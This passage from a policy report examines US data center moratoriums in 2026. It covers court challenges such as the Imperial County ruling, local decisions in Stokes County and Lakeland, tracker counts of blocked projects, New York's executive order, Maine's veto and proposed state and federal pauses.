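In Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026), dated August 21, Jones ordered the county to set aside both the original freeze and the extension. The supervisors had written in the June ordinance that permits "may result" in data centers that conflict with zoning rules the county was considering. Jones found that this described a possible conflict with unfinished rules but identified no harm to the public.

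The supervisors made a stronger case in the July ordinance. They wrote that permits "would result" in such a conflict, and that staff could approve several pending by-right applications without a vote. Jones accepted that development was imminent. But the county still referred only to "potential harms" and "concerns regarding adverse effects", and did not name a specific harm.

Jones compared the case with two earlier appeals court decisions. In *216 Sutter Bay Associates v. County of Sutter* (1997), the county had explained that development agreements were about to take effect and could radically change its character before voters could act. In *California Charter Schools Association v. City of Huntington Park* (2019), the city had cited inquiries from schools and a need for new rules, but the court found those reasons insufficient.

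The second decision is a warning to other California governments, many of which adopt a pause because a developer has asked about a site and the code has no suitable rules. Those facts alone do not show an immediate threat. A city that copies a neighboring city's ordinance may also adopt inadequate findings.

Jones wrote that he would not have tested or reweighed the county's facts if it had explained how the approvals would cause harm. The supervisors could, for example, have described how a particular project's water demand would affect other users. By June they had heard months of complaints about water and power, so leaving out such details was an avoidable mistake.

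Jones did not decide whether the county had unfairly targeted Rucci, or how the freeze affected applications that staff had already accepted as complete. He also refused to order the county to process Rucci's applications in a particular way. According to inewsource, Rucci said before the freeze that the board could not retroactively stop approved projects, and the county's lawyer, Geoffrey Holbrook, replied that no pending application had vested rights.

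Rucci, the developer, had defeated the moratorium but still couldn't build. In a separate case soon afterward, Judge L. Brooks Anderholt overturned the project's approval and ruled that county officials had illegally shielded it from state environmental review (Suzuki (2026), in *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*).

The county announced on August 31 that it was drafting a replacement to address the court's concerns. On October 6 the supervisors voted to reinstate a temporary freeze, and two of them also wanted a special election on data centers (Suzuki, 2026, *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers*). If the board used the same urgency procedure, the new freeze would have needed an extension by about November 20. Rucci could challenge the new findings too, but he now also has to complete the environmental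 review.

### Constitutional claims and large demands for damages

Developers can also bring claims under the US Constitution. Hexa Builders is seeking $300 million from Monroe Township, New Jersey, over the township's ban on data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hexa sued on June 5, after the township deemed its application incomplete. The company argues that the township violated the Fourteenth Amendment by treating Hexa's project differently from warehouses and other buildings with similar effects. It also claims that the ban violates its right to free speech.

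Courts would usually defer to the zoning decision on the unequal treatment claim unless Hexa can show that officials singled it out. The free speech claim seems harder to win, because a ban on a type of building applies regardless of what anyone uses the servers to say.

Hexa's lawyer says the $300 million reflects the lost value of the project, but a developer can demand far more than it has spent or will recover. The developer that sued Hill County for $100 million had invested nearly $1 million, according to its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026). It settled for $100,000. Still, a small county may not want to risk a trial. Hill County repealed its pause eight days after the developer sued, and Logan County's lawyer disowned the county's pause two days after Hut 8 threatened to sue.

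## Stokes County, Lakeland and the case against moratoriums

Fear of a lawsuit can also keep a local government from adopting a moratorium. In Forsyth County, North Carolina, a proposed pause failed around the end of September 2026 after the county attorney warned of possible legal challenges, as Laissle (2026) reported in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*. Commissioners in neighboring Stokes County, who had rejected a pause in July, seem to have been more concerned about money.

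### Why Stokes County rejected a pause

Engineered Land Solutions (ELS), a Charlotte company, wants to build a data center campus called Project Delta on 1,845 acres of forest and farmland near the town of Walnut Cove. It would be one of the largest in the state, according to *The data center boom — and its tax promises — run into rural resistance* (Skibell, 2026). ELS promises 250 to 500 jobs and up to $40 million a year in tax revenue. The county is financially distressed, with a median annual income of around $46,000.

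On January 12 the commissioners voted 3-2 to rezone the land, against their planning board's advice, while hundreds of people outside booed. Commissioner Sonya Cox said residents wanted a new hospital, water and sewer lines, and "more than four deputies on the roads at one time" (WHQR, 2026). She told the meeting that she did not particularly want a data center but wanted what the revenue could buy.

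Property owners and two environmental groups sued in March. In April the commissioners voided the approval, so ELS had to apply again. County Manager Jeff Sanborn admitted that the county had not notified residents within the time state law requires, according to WHQR's *Stokes County voids data center rezoning after lawsuit* (2026).

In July the planning board voted 6-1 to recommend a six-month moratorium (WHQR, *Stokes planning board backs pause on data center development*, 2026). Members wanted time to study environmental and safety concerns. The commissioners rejected the moratorium on July 13. Cox said a formal pause was unnecessary and that the board would not be rushed into decisions on future proposals (WHQR, *Stokes commission rejects six-month data center moratorium*, 2026).

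The same night, the commissioners voted 3-2 to allow data centers in heavy manufacturing districts with conditional zoning, so the board still decides each application. The Southern Coalition for Social Justice (2026), whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs, objected that the new rules required no setbacks and set no limits on water or generators. The board can negotiate these terms for each project, but only if it knows what to ask for.

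Cox was right that the board could keep control without a moratorium, but a moratorium would have committed it to waiting. ELS reapplied the next week. On August 13 the planning board voted 5-2 against the project (WFAE, *Planning board again recommends denial of Stokes data center*, 2026). The commissioners approved it anyway on September 14, nine weeks after Cox's assurance. *Inside Stokes County's latest vote on the Project Delta data center* (Laissle, 2026) describes the decision as another 3-2 vote.

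Eight months passed between the two approvals, so the county's notice error delayed Project Delta longer than the proposed pause would have. Environmental advocates have since filed another suit, alleging that the commissioners did not thoroughly review research before the vote (Laissle, *Stokes County faces new lawsuit over massive data center project*, 2026). A pause would not have prevented a lawsuit, but a written study would have helped the county respond to this allegation.

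### Lakeland's pause on data centers of every size

Lakeland, Florida, a city between Tampa and Orlando, adopted a one-year moratorium on August 3. The dispute began with Project Swan, a proposed 600,000-square-foot data center. The developer withdrew the plan a day after more than 50 residents came to a City Commission meeting to oppose it, according to WUSF's *Facing intense opposition, developer voluntarily ends Lakeland data center quest* (2026).

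City Attorney Palmer Davis brought a draft moratorium to the commission on July 6. Florida law requires a newspaper notice at least ten days before a hearing, and the local paper had failed to print it. The city heard comments that day but moved the formal hearings to July 20 and August 3, avoiding the kind of mistake that had undone Stokes County's first approval.

The final vote was 4-3. LkldNow (2026), a local news site, reported that all three dissenters said they supported a pause but found this one too broad. The pause covers any data center, however small, that mainly serves outside customers, plus any other new electricity customer that would use at least 50 MW. Server rooms that support a hospital or another business are exempt.

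The dissenters had a point. According to WUSF (2026), Davis himself had advised the city in June to focus on facilities with exceptionally large power demands, and pointed to the 50 MW threshold in a new state law. He later argued that the existing code gave staff no clear basis for approving a small data center while rejecting a large one. But one existing site, run by Cologix, draws about 0.35 MW, as much as 300 average homes. It can't expand during the pause, although few of the residents' worries apply to a site that small.

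Data centers were not on Lakeland's list of permitted uses, so staff already considered them prohibited. The moratorium probably has more effect through the city's electric utility, which will not connect new data centers even outside the city limits. One speaker said nearly 70% of the utility's service area is outside the city.

The utility's largest customer on a single meter uses about 18 MW. Tyler Lohmiller of Ryan Companies, the developer of Project Swan, told the July meeting that the site would need roughly 100 MW. Scott Bishop, the utility's acting general manager, supported the moratorium because he wanted time to decide who pays for new equipment and what happens if a customer cancels.

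### Lost tax revenue and jobs

Revenue is the strongest argument against a pause in a poor county. Business North Carolina (2026) reported that Drew Nations, the chief executive of ELS, told commissioners the Project Delta land brings in less than $8,000 a year in property tax. If the site produced a tenth of the promised $40 million a year, the county would collect 500 times as much as it does now. The full amount would be about $900 a year for each of the county's roughly 45,000 residents. Commissioners who approved the project in September pointed to that revenue, according to Laissle's *Stokes County votes clear the way for massive, controversial data center* (2026).

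Data centers can bring in substantial tax revenue, as they do in Loudoun County, Virginia. The county's 2025 budget includes $670 million in equipment taxes, or about $2.7 million per data center, not counting taxes on land and buildings. Project Delta's $40 million would equal the equipment taxes from about 15 average Loudoun data centers.

At a property tax rate of 0.6%, for example, the site would need about $6.7 billion of taxable property to produce $40 million a year. A campus of 1,845 acres could hold that much, but the estimate depends on what tenants install. One resident pointed out that no tenant had committed to the site in January. ELS had not presented a detailed site plan either, according to Inside Climate News' *In N.C., Stokes County Approves a Data Center Rezoning*. The first lawsuit accused commissioners of relying on "false or materially incomplete premises" about jobs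 and taxes.

Tax breaks can also shrink the revenue. Jackson and Bernard advise officials to limit them, to ask for the models behind any revenue projection, and to avoid making a local budget depend on data centers.

ELS spokesperson Pat Ryan warned in March that the lawsuit could mean higher taxes and no raises for teachers, according to WFDD's *Developer responds to lawsuit challenging Stokes data center* (2026). That overstates the risk, because the county has never had money from the project, so losing it would not change the current budget.

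Supporters of pauses reply that a pause delays revenue rather than eliminating it. If future revenue is discounted at 8% a year, a six-month delay reduces its value by about 4% and a one-year delay by about 7%, provided the developer stays. A one-in-ten chance of driving the project away would cost the county more, on average, than either delay.

The jobs argument is weaker because a data center may need only 75 to 100 permanent staff, the range the Prince George's County task force heard. ELS's promise of 250 to 500 jobs is plausible for several large buildings, though that is only one job for every four to seven acres. Jackson and Bernard add that many developers bring in construction workers from other states. They recommend that any agreement specify the number of permanent jobs and tie tax breaks to it.

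At the Lakeland vote, resident Ashley Bowers-McRander cited a Georgia Tech study that found some economic gains from data centers in metropolitan areas but little measurable benefit in rural ones. Stokes County is rural but belongs to the Winston-Salem metropolitan area, so it is unclear which finding applies there. A county government can collect property tax from a data center even if the wider economy gains little.

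### Lost investment and projects that move next door

The Data Center Coalition's warning that San Marcos looked "closed for business" was about a ban with no end date. A pause of a few months is a milder signal, but developers still fight pauses hard. In Hill County, Texas, they called one official as late as 10 p.m. the night before the vote, and their representatives told commissioners that they were bringing money for schools and roads, The Texas Tribune reported. The county had little basis for judging what it might lose, because its top elected official knew of at least eight projects only through word of mouth about farmers who had sold land.

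Guy LaLonde, a Lakeland commissioner who voted for the moratorium, argued that a company serious about coming to the city could wait a year. Lohmiller's behavior gives that argument some support. About a month after withdrawing Project Swan, when the moratorium was already drafted, Lohmiller said at the July hearing that "we're here to partner with the city of Lakeland", according to LkldNow. But one developer isn't much evidence, and a company with several possible sites has less reason to wait.

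Uncertainty about the end date may do more damage than the pause itself. Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?*, from a trade group whose members design data centers, warns that moratoriums can last too long and lead developers to abandon projects. DeKalb County, Georgia, extended its moratorium well past the original 100 days. Nobody appears to have measured whether data center moratoriums also discourage other kinds of business.

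When a developer does leave, the project may end up nearby. By July at least 28 other places in North Carolina had moratoriums, including Surry County, just west of Stokes, and the town of Mayodan to the east. A developer turned away from either could now apply in Stokes County. But there is no sign that Project Delta or the 4.5-million-square-foot data center proposed in Fort Meade, Florida, moved from somewhere else. Fort Meade is in the same county as Lakeland but outside the city's control.

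Lakeland addresses this problem by refusing utility service beyond its borders. This prevents a developer from building just outside the city and using the city's power, but it doesn't affect sites that another utility serves. Most places with a moratorium don't own a utility, so they can't do this.

The claim that moratoriums push data centers into neighboring communities is plausible, since developers often consider several sites, but so far it rests on individual cases. No national count of relocated projects seems to exist.

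### How many projects local opposition has stopped

Trackers have published several estimates for 2026, and they measure different things.

| Source | Period | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) | January to March | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion | Blocked or delayed by local opposition |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) | April to June | 45 projects, $68 billion | Blocked or delayed by local opposition |
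| Relae, in Johnson (2026), *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* | July to September | 16 projects | Stopped by community opposition |
| SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware | To October | Three projects | Delayed by local moratoriums |

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI company 10a Labs, tracks disputes over individual projects. It sells its full reports, so outsiders can't easily check which projects it includes. Its totals for the first two quarters add up to 120 projects and $198 billion, but that sum could count a project twice if opponents delayed it in both quarters. A delay of a few weeks may also count the same as a cancellation.

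Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, uses a stricter measure. It counted 16 stopped projects in the quarter, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted that quarter at $64 billion, or about $4 billion per project if it refers to the same 16. The figure matches the $64 billion estimate from early 2025, so it needs some caution. Johnson gives the total since 2024 as $271 million, which is almost certainly a mistake for $271 billion.

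The trackers agree that opposition is stopping more projects than it did in 2025. Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) also found a record number of cancellations in the first quarter after local pushback.

Local opposition can stop or delay a project without a moratorium, which probably explains most of the gap between 16 and three. Project Swan's developer withdrew two months before Lakeland had a moratorium, and Project Delta lost eight months in a county that never adopted one. Both would count as successes for local opposition, but SemiAnalysis was looking for planned projects that a moratorium had held up.

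Data Center Watch's count of blocked and delayed projects also fell by 40% between the first and second quarters, while the number of moratoriums kept growing. Data Center Watch reports in *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) that governments increasingly act before anyone has proposed a specific project. If such a moratorium keeps a developer from ever applying, a tracker has no project to count. The SemiAnalysis figure of three also leaves out these cases, so it is best read as a minimum.

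### Has national construction slowed?

There is little sign so far of a slowdown in data center construction. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that construction starts are still rising sharply despite delays, cancellations and moratoriums. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that investment also kept rising in the second quarter while opponents were blocking projects. Engineering Inc. reports that Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, has grown to more than $50 billion. That is more than three-quarters of the value of all projects reportedly halted in the third quarter.

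In late July, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that as much as half of the capacity due that year could arrive late. The summer's moratoriums can't explain much of this delay, because a data center due to open in 2026 would normally have been under construction by July, and most moratoriums exempt such projects. Waiting for grid power is a more likely cause.

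The hundreds of pauses could still reduce building later. They mostly stop applications, and a large project can take a year or more to get from application to construction, so any drop should appear in 2027 or 2028.

Uko reported that some members of Congress reject slowing construction because they fear losing ground to China in AI, and that President Donald Trump said communities that oppose data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor". Brookings expects local moratoriums to have little effect on projects already under way and sees no reason to think they will reduce demand for computing. If that is right, the pauses pose little threat to national AI capacity and are also a poor way for residents to try to slow AI down.

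### Pauses that study nothing

Brookings mainly objects that a moratorium can quiet a dispute without resolving it. It expects the anger to return when the pause ends unless officials also make companies disclose more and bring residents and developers together. It also opposes long bans, preferring reporting requirements, community benefit agreements and enforceable protections for electricity customers.

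Engineering Inc. also argues that some of the opposition to data centers is really about AI, for which they are a convenient symbol. It recommends that officials address each concern with its own remedy, such as rate design for electricity costs or setbacks for noise. The advice is sensible, but a developer who applies before those rules exist may not have to follow them.

Jackson and Bernard, who reviewed 17 guides, respond that officials don't have to start from nothing. A council could take from those guides a list of studies to require from developers, rules for closing a site and restoring the land, and penalties that increase with each violation. Jackson and Bernard also recommend presenting a final evaluation to the public before any important vote. A council with this much material has a weak excuse for ending a year-long pause without a draft.

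Lakeland at least began with a plan. The city wrote in its ordinance that it needs the time for technical analysis, coordination with the utility, public input, drafting and hearings (City of Lakeland, 2026). Mike Schmidt, an engineer whose former company advised the utility, urged the commission to hire an independent firm that understands how data centers work. The pause expires in August 2027 unless extended, and the commissioners can end it earlier if staff finish their work.

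## State and federal responses

By July 2026, lawmakers in 15 states had proposed statewide moratoriums, which would keep developers from avoiding one county's moratorium by applying in the next. Two legislatures, in Maine and New York, passed bills. Maine's governor vetoed that state's bill in April, and New York's governor set aside hers in July and issued a narrower order.

### New York's bill and the governor's order

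The New York legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4. The bill started as a three-year pause, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), but lawmakers cut it to one year. Governor Kathy Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the bill. On July 14 she signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide moratorium in the US.

The table draws mainly on *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, and on the comparison in Assemblymember Anna Kelles's *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*.

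| | Legislature's bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| What stops | State permits for new large data centers | Discretionary state environmental permits, including for expansions |
| When it ends | After one year | When the state submits its final environmental review |
| Who pays for grid costs | A separate rate class for data centers | Regulators must consider a fund that data centers pay into |
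| Community benefits | Required | Guidance for local negotiations |
| Position in early December 2026 | Awaiting the governor's decision | In force |

The order does not affect sites between 20 and 50 MW. Davis Polk advises clients to consider whether they can bring a project below 50 MW. They can't do that by dividing a campus into smaller buildings, because the order counts everything on the same or adjoining sites together. Calling the project something else doesn't help either. A developer in Albany describes its proposal as an "edge" data center for local customers, but at 180 MW it is more than three times the threshold.

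The order also allows many approvals to continue. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation must hold applications for discretionary permits, which officials can refuse on their own judgment, but it can still decide applications it had found complete before July 14. It can also give routine approvals, such as coverage under an existing general permit for water discharges. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

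Local governments can also keep approving data centers. The planning board in Massena, near the Canadian border, was reviewing a 635 MW proposal in June, and the order does not stop the board from approving it. But that project would have 316 diesel generators, so it would almost certainly need a state air permit before it could open. A site with fewer generators and little water use might not need any of the permits that Hochul paused.

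The number of proposals explains some of the urgency. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that by May 2026 developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts (GW) of data centers to New York's grid, with more than 8 GW of that requested in 2025. The state's record peak demand is about 34 GW. As in Ohio, many of these projects may never be built.

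### What New York has to study

Hochul gave the main task, preparing a generic environmental impact statement, to the Department of Public Service, which works for the state's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission. The statement is a single review of large data centers as a group and must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities.

The order also gave the state's economic development agency 60 days to publish guidance on community benefits such as childcare, local hiring and payments into a community fund. It gave a working group on grid connections 90 days to report. The environmental department has until July 2027 to report on whether data centers need new rules for taking water.

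The pause ends when the department submits its final review, which the governor's office said could take up to a year, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*. News reports, including Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), described the pause as lasting up to one year, but that is more an estimate than a deadline, because the pause will continue if the review runs late.

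The New York legislature's bill would pause permits for one year, but the Rockefeller Institute reports that the study the bill requires is due no sooner than 18 months after it becomes law. The state could therefore start issuing permits again at least six months before it had the results.

On September 17, the commission issued a draft scope, a plan for what the review will examine. According to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), a local news report, the draft includes farmland and public health, which Kelles had found missing from the order along with electronic waste.

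Environmental groups still consider the plan too narrow. On November 4, the last day for comments, 24 of them wrote to the commission to object that the draft was mostly about how data centers connect to the grid, according to Earthjustice's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, also complained that the review includes no outcome in which the data centers aren't built.

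Earthjustice and the local news report can both be right, even though the report says the review would consider "taking no action". The commission is reviewing possible changes to its connection and cost rules, so "no action" probably means keeping the current rules, under which developers could still build. If so, the review won't show what New York would be like without the new data centers, and Earthjustice has a good point.

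State Senator Liz Krueger, Kelles and 54 other legislators asked on October 16 for 120 days of public comment and five hearings. The comment period lasted 48 days and ended on November 4. A 120-day period would have run into January 2027 and made it harder to finish the review by July, but under the order, a delay would also have kept the pause in place.

The commission held a technical conference on October 28 about how to power the data centers. Presenters assumed that the state would rely on fossil fuels for this until sometime between 2035 and 2040, according to Earthjustice's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026). State law requires zero-emission electricity by 2040. Earthjustice has asked for a second conference on renewable power.

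By early December, almost five months into the pause, the two sides were still arguing over the draft scope. The commission has to settle the scope, write the review, hold a hearing and respond to comments, so finishing by July 2027 looks optimistic.

### Will Hochul sign the bill after all?

In July the Rockland County Business Journal expected Hochul to veto the legislature's bill because she had issued the order. Supporters kept pressing her to sign it and rallied on December 2 as the bill headed to her desk, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026). Two days later Hochul published an op-ed, which Earthjustice welcomed in *AI Data Centers Must Bring Their Own NEW, RENEWABLE Energy* (2026) as a sign that she would approve the bill and end the state power authority's subsidies for data centers.

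Signing the bill would lower the threshold to 20 MW and, if the year runs from the governor's signature, extend the pause to December 2027. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) reports that large data centers would have to buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, and that some of the rules could apply to existing sites. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* adds that builders would have to use American iron and steel and pay prevailing wages. New York governors often agree on changes with legislators before signing, so the final law may be weaker than the June text.

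Hochul's plan would make large data centers supply their own power or pay a premium. This could protect other customers from higher bills, but Earthjustice expects gas to supply about 80% of the energy from projects that supply their own power over the next five years. The plan could therefore worsen complaints about air pollution, as the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, did.

### Maine's veto and the mill in Jay

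Maine nearly enacted a moratorium three months before New York acted. On April 14 its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped state and local approvals for data centers above 20 MW until November 2027 while a new council studied them. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24.

In her veto letter, Mills (2026) wrote that she would have signed the moratorium bill if lawmakers had exempted one project, a data center in Jay, about 60 miles north of Portland, at the site of a paper mill that closed in 2023. The developer promised to spend $550 million and create up to 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*.

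The town of Jay, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had all asked Mills to protect the data center project, which the state was about to stop. The dispute differed from most of those that led to local moratoriums, in which residents opposed a data center that officials had approved or were considering.

Lawmakers had tried to add an exemption process for Jay and another project in Sanford, News From The States reported, but the legislature rejected an exemption. Representative Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, called the veto "simply wrong" and said it put all of Maine's electricity customers at risk for the sake of one project. Her argument about scale is fair, but Maine had only nine data centers, and exempting Jay would have kept the pause for everyone else, which was most of what the legislature wanted.

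Nearly all Democratic legislators supported the bill, but their support fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Mills said she would set up a similar study council anyway. She also signed a separate bill that keeps data centers out of state business incentive programs.

### Bills in the other states

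No other state legislature had passed a moratorium by July 1. The terms of the bills below come mostly from the Rockefeller Institute. The bills' outcomes come from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), as Engineering Inc. reported them, and from Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026).

| State | Smallest site covered | Length | Fate by July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
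| Georgia | No minimum | To December 2028 | Failed to advance |
| Maryland | No minimum | Until lawmakers pass rules on building power plants with data centers | Failed |
| Michigan | No minimum | To April 2027 | Pending |
| Minnesota | 100 MW | To July 2027 or later | Failed |
| New Hampshire | No minimum | One year | Failed |
| Oklahoma | 100 MW | To November 2029 | Failed |
| Pennsylvania | 25 MW | Three years | Pending |
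| South Carolina | 5 MW | Until lawmakers adopt an oversight framework | Pending |
| South Dakota | 50 MW | To June 30, 2027 | Failed |
| Vermont | 100 MW | To 2030 | Pending |
| Virginia | 1 MW | To July 2028, or until utilities meet all pending requests for power | Continued |
| Wisconsin | 100 MW | Until data centers meet certain conditions | Failed |

These bills had sponsors from both parties. In March, MultiState counted 14 bills in 11 states, none of which had passed even one chamber. It attributed this to lawmakers weighing residents' concerns against economic development. Timing probably mattered too. Most state legislatures adjourn by early summer, before the surge of local votes in July, whereas city and county councils meet all year.

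Counts of the states involved vary as much as the local counts do. NCSL counted six states in February, according to its energy specialist McWard (2026), and 15 by July 1. The Rockefeller Institute counted 14 in June, the same states as NCSL's 15 except Delaware.

After the July count, the law firm WilmerHale reported only six states because it was counting bills similar to one in Congress that would halt all data center construction until lawmakers pass safeguards on AI. Many state bills are much narrower. The broadest definition would bring the total above 15. Stateside includes a Kansas bill that would pause data centers only in counties short of water, but Kansas is not on NCSL's list.

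### What states chose instead of a pause

Maryland regulates data centers at the state level, but its counties are the ones stopping them. A state moratorium bill, HB 120, would have blocked new data centers until lawmakers passed rules tying them to gas or nuclear plants big enough to power them. The Maryland Tech Council (2026), an industry group, said "stiff opposition" kept the bill in committee.

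Maryland Governor Wes Moore has resisted a pause and at first also opposed a study. In 2025 he vetoed a bill for a $502,000 study of how data centers affect the state's environment, energy and economy. The legislature overrode his veto, and the study was due in September 2026, Wilson reported in The Baltimore Sun.

In May 2026, Maryland Governor Wes Moore signed the Utility RELIEF Act, an energy package meant to make data center companies more transparent and have them pay a fair share of energy costs. The state's registry of data centers' electricity and water use opens in January 2027. It will give counties figures that developers have often withheld from them, but it won't limit any project.

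Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that wants a national moratorium, objected that the act encourages costly nuclear and gas plants for data centers. More than 250 organizations have joined its call for a pause.

Moore announced a further plan on September 23, six weeks before the midterm elections. It proposed regulations but no pause or ban, according to *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan* (Willis and Wintrode, 2026). By contrast, Maryland's Prince George's and Montgomery counties had adopted long pauses in July, and Anne Arundel County adopted one in September.

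Laws about who pays for power have been easier to pass than moratoriums. NCSL (2026) lists measures on electricity rates or contracts for large customers in Maryland, Oregon, Minnesota, Utah and Idaho. The minimum load that counts as a large customer ranges from 20 to 100 MW, depending on the state. These laws usually lead to large-load tariffs like the one Ohio's regulator approved in 2025.

New Jersey passed three laws in early July 2026. One creates a separate process for setting data centers' rates. Another ends a bonus that utilities earn for belonging to PJM, and the third requires utilities to get state approval for more kinds of transmission projects, as Earthjustice's *Governor Hochul* (2026) explains. The laws address costs that counties can't control, though New Jersey still can't set PJM's capacity price.

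Lawmakers in some states want developers to compensate the places where they build. A Michigan bill would block local site plan approvals and grid connections until the developer signs a community benefit agreement covering subjects such as hiring, water and infrastructure costs. At least six states besides Michigan and New York considered similar requirements in 2026, according to WilmerHale. In Congress, Representative Robert Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a bill that would make these agreements a condition of federal tax credits for data centers.

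Legally requiring developers to reach an agreement with the town before connecting to the grid would help small towns most, because they have little bargaining power and developers couldn't refuse to negotiate. But the requirement would do little for residents who don't want the data center on any terms, and a town that badly needs revenue could still accept a poor deal.

Missouri lawmakers proposed a bill that would keep hyperscale data centers off farmland, residential land and conservation land, and at least five miles from state waters. Depending on which waters count, the bill could rule out much of the state.

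States are also reconsidering the tax breaks that attracted data centers. Maine cut data centers off from business incentives, and Hochul has been discussing with lawmakers how to end New York's sales tax exemption, a change that requires legislation. Maryland kept its exemption on data center equipment but tightened other rules.

Colorado, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and South Dakota considered new incentives for data centers, with conditions on energy, the environment and jobs, according to a memo by the North Dakota Legislature. New Hampshire and South Dakota also had bills to keep data centers out. Ending a tax break has an advantage over a moratorium because it saves the state money even if the developer builds anyway, but it is unlikely to stop a project that already has power and land.

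### When a higher government overrules a local one

State preemption can force a local government to accept data centers or prevent it from approving them. A 2025 Texas law made local pauses harder to impose, and a state senator says the San Marcos ban violates it.

Several of the failed statewide moratorium bills would have overruled local governments that wanted data centers, leaving them without the revenue. The bills in Georgia, Michigan and South Carolina would have barred cities and counties from approving data centers, and Maine's would have overruled the town of Jay.

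Pennsylvania's bill would have imposed a three-year statewide pause on sites of 25 MW or more and let municipalities prohibit data centers. Municipalities can't pause development on their own, so the power to prohibit data centers could have mattered more than the statewide pause.

The federal government has mostly tried to speed construction. President Donald Trump included data centers in his AI Action Plan in July 2025. That month he ordered federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centers and offer federal land for them. His order covers projects that need at least 100 MW or $500 million of investment. On private land, the order can remove a federal delay but leaves a county's moratorium in force.

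In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considers burdensome. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and called for a legislative proposal for Congress to override them. But it barred officials from proposing to override state laws on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. The administration's best-known attempt to preempt state AI laws therefore left most local moratoriums alone. Congress could still go further, since a federal law can override local zoning and an executive order generally can't.

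Developers may sue before Congress acts. The law firm WilmerHale expects lawsuits arguing that moratoriums conflict with the Federal Power Act or unfairly burden interstate commerce. The main cases so far have concerned state law, such as whether Hill County had any zoning power. A ruling on federal grounds could affect moratoriums in every state.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced an identical bill in the House on June 24. The legislation would stop construction of new data centers nationwide until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence".

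Unlike a local pause, this one would end only when Congress agreed on how to regulate AI, so it could last for years. It would also stop projects that met every local condition, even in a town like Jay that wanted one. That is the purpose for people who mainly fear AI, but it is a very indirect remedy for those worried about noise or water bills.

A national pause would answer the objection that projects just move elsewhere in the country, but not the objection that they move abroad. The idea has had little support in Congress, according to *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* (Urwin, 2026). The bills expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would then have to reintroduce them.

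### The November elections

Willis and Wintrode reported that data centers had become a leading political issue in Maryland by September. But the clearest votes on data centers in 2026 were on local measures, and voters almost always chose tighter control.

Few of these questions were simple yes-or-no votes on a data center. Earlier in the year, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a rule that gives them a say over special tax districts worth more than $10 million. Officials in Janesville, Wisconsin, planned a vote on whether developments above $450 million should need voter approval. Such rules last longer than a moratorium and let residents judge each project, although they also apply to factories and other large developments.

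Campaigners also proposed statewide moratorium initiatives in California and Ohio. Stateside described the Ohio campaign as unlikely to collect enough signatures for the November ballot. Gathering signatures across a large state costs far more than bringing residents to a county meeting, which may be one reason data center opponents have won much more often locally.

A vote on a single data center measure is better evidence of what residents want than a governor's election, which people decide for many reasons. Liz Moran of Earthjustice read too much into the midterms when she said two days afterward that the election had confirmed that Hochul "did the right thing" with her moratorium.

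### What carries over into 2027

Sponsors of most 2026 moratorium bills have to reintroduce them, because the states whose bills NCSL still listed as pending in July all elected new legislatures in November. Michigan's proposed pause would have ended in April 2027 anyway.

Virginia's legislature carried HB 1515 over to its 2027 session. The bill would stop local governments from approving rezonings, special exceptions and site plans for almost any data center until July 2028. State law has mostly kept counties from adopting such a pause themselves, but the bill would impose one on every county, including those that want more data centers. Roanoke's council might welcome the bill, but some other local officials have asked only for the power to decide for themselves.

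Texas lawmakers return in January and may revisit local powers over data centers. New York lawmakers would have to act to end the sales tax exemption, whether or not Hochul signs the moratorium bill.
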